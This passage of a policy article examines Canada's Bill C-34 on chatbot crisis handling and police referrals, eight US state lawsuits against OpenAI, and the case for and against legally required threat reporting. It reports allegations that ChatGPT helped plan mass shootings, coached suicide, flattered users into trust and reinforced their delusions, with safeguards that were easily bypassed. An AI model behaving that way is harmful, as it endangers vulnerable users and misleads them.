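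If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct them to a crisis service where they could talk to a person at that moment. This is broader than the American laws, but if a teenager were planning a school shooting, the chatbot would only have to give them a phone number, and the school would not be alerted. Depending on how long the interruption must last, the rule might also bring back the abrupt endings that OpenAI had abandoned.

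Each company would also give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a safety plan. The plan would have to include the company's criteria for notifying police, "if any", the number of times it had done so, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation, but the list of agencies could still reveal much more than OpenAI's bare total of 200 referrals. The bill doesn't require companies to disclose how many reports turned out to be mistaken.

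### A threshold without a duty

Bill C-34 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

That is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk, because the danger doesn't have to be imminent. In Canadian law, reasonable grounds to suspect something also require less evidence than reasonable grounds to believe it. Van Rootselaar's messages of June 2025 would very likely have met the threshold, but many harmless users' messages might too. The Commission could narrow the test by specifying the circumstances, and would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression in doing so.

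The guidelines would also cover what information to send. The Commission could recommend including the chatbot's replies, which police reportedly did not get from OpenAI in the cases of Darren Zhou and the Brazilian farmer.

But the bill does not require chatbot companies to follow the guidelines. Its penalties can reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offenses, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. They would apply to a company that had no crisis measures, but apparently not to one that read a threat and ignored the guidelines. That company might still lose a negligence suit, because a court could treat an official guideline as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. The guidelines could therefore strengthen future claims that a company had a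 duty to warn.

In a statement by its attorney general, Niki Sharma, the Government of British Columbia (2026) welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" the province had asked for. Fraser Valley Today reported that Marc Miller, the federal culture minister, told Sharma his government wanted guidelines to set out companies' responsibility to report. Guidelines are easier to change than a law, which is useful while nobody knows how many reports a given threshold would produce. Sharma objects that a company could continue to set its own test, as OpenAI did in June 2025.

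The bill is still some way from becoming law. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of November 16 (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By December 5, one day of testimony remained, and the committee was due to take up amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he appeared before the committee, but the main disputes are about an age limit of 16 for social media accounts and the definition of hate speech. The government has a majority, so it can add a duty to report if it changes its mind.

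### The eight state lawsuits

American states can also press companies by suing them under existing laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that Kentucky's suit against Character.AI was the first by a state against a chatbot company, and that some companies were already changing their practices to prepare for investigations. Florida, which is also conducting the criminal investigation of OpenAI, sued the company in June.

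On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. The main charge is that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful.

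The states give examples of ChatGPT promoting or assisting violence and suicide, or failing to discourage them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT helped users plan mass shootings. The states also accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then reinforcing their delusions. They cite easily bypassed safeguards, rushed testing, and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as evidence that the safety promises were false. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "coaching people to commit suicide" while claiming that ChatGPT was safe.

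OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Many of the new protections came after the deaths of Adam Raine and Suzanne Eberson Adams, so they aren't evidence that earlier promises were true.

By suing over safety promises, the states avoid the hardest question in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, which is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. They can argue instead that the company misled consumers. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The states can use this admission to show that the company knew about the problem, while OpenAI can answer that it told the public.

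OpenAI has reason to take the suits seriously, because states won $942 million from Meta with a similar approach. But only eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, sued OpenAI in October, compared with 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. A victory would press OpenAI to change ChatGPT's answers and its advertising. It would do less to make the company call the police, because the main complaint is about what OpenAI promised consumers.

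### Should the law require referrals?

One reason to require referrals is that companies use different standards. OpenAI reports "imminent and credible" risks, and Character.AI may report users "in serious cases", so the same message could lead to a police visit or have no consequences, depending on the app. With a public rule, users would also know in advance what a company might report.

Another reason is accountability, since a company may have to apologize for breaking its own policy but can be penalized for breaking a law. Giansante points out that the law requires banks to report transactions they suspect of financing terrorism, and argues that no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at risk.

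Canada's reporting system for banks differs from the design in C-34. Banks send their reports to a federal agency, FINTRAC, which analyzes them and decides what to pass to the police. A similar agency for violent threats could check a message against police records before officers went to someone's home. It would also give the government a growing file of private conversations, most of them probably from harmless people.

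The main practical objection to a legal duty to report threats is that companies would report too much. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that even health professionals struggle to assess threats, although they know a patient's history. A chatbot company usually has only fragments of text, and a legal duty would encourage it to report when in doubt. CIGI notes that the police had the missing context in the Tumbler Ridge case. That is also a reason to tell the police, as long as they don't have too many other reports to read. A cybersecurity law expert told paNOW that Canada could pass a reporting law, but that it would not be simple.

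Privacy advocates fear that even C-34 goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian legal advocacy group carries on its website, predicts that large penalties will push companies to monitor chats and disclose them to police. The prediction about disclosure seems overstated, because the bill doesn't require reporting. The prediction about monitoring is more convincing. C-34 explicitly doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, but a chatbot can't interrupt someone who says they intend to kill unless software recognizes what they wrote. The software could do this without a human reading the conversation, though a company worried about penalties might want staff to check. The bill also exempts private messages between people on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots.

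A law that required companies to scan chats could also make attackers harder to convict. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the state, so it normally doesn't apply when OpenAI scans chats under its own policy. But if a law required the scanning, a defendant could argue that OpenAI was acting as an agent of the police and needed a warrant. In 1989 the US Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. If a judge accepted the argument about chatbots, prosecutors might be unable to use the messages as evidence.

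Congress largely avoided this problem with child sexual abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find but not to look for it. Courts have generally treated the companies' voluntary searches as private. A law on violent threats could work the same way, but it would depend on companies choosing to look. Canada's constitution has a similar protection against unreasonable searches, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official statement on the constitutional rights that the bill may affect, lists this protection.
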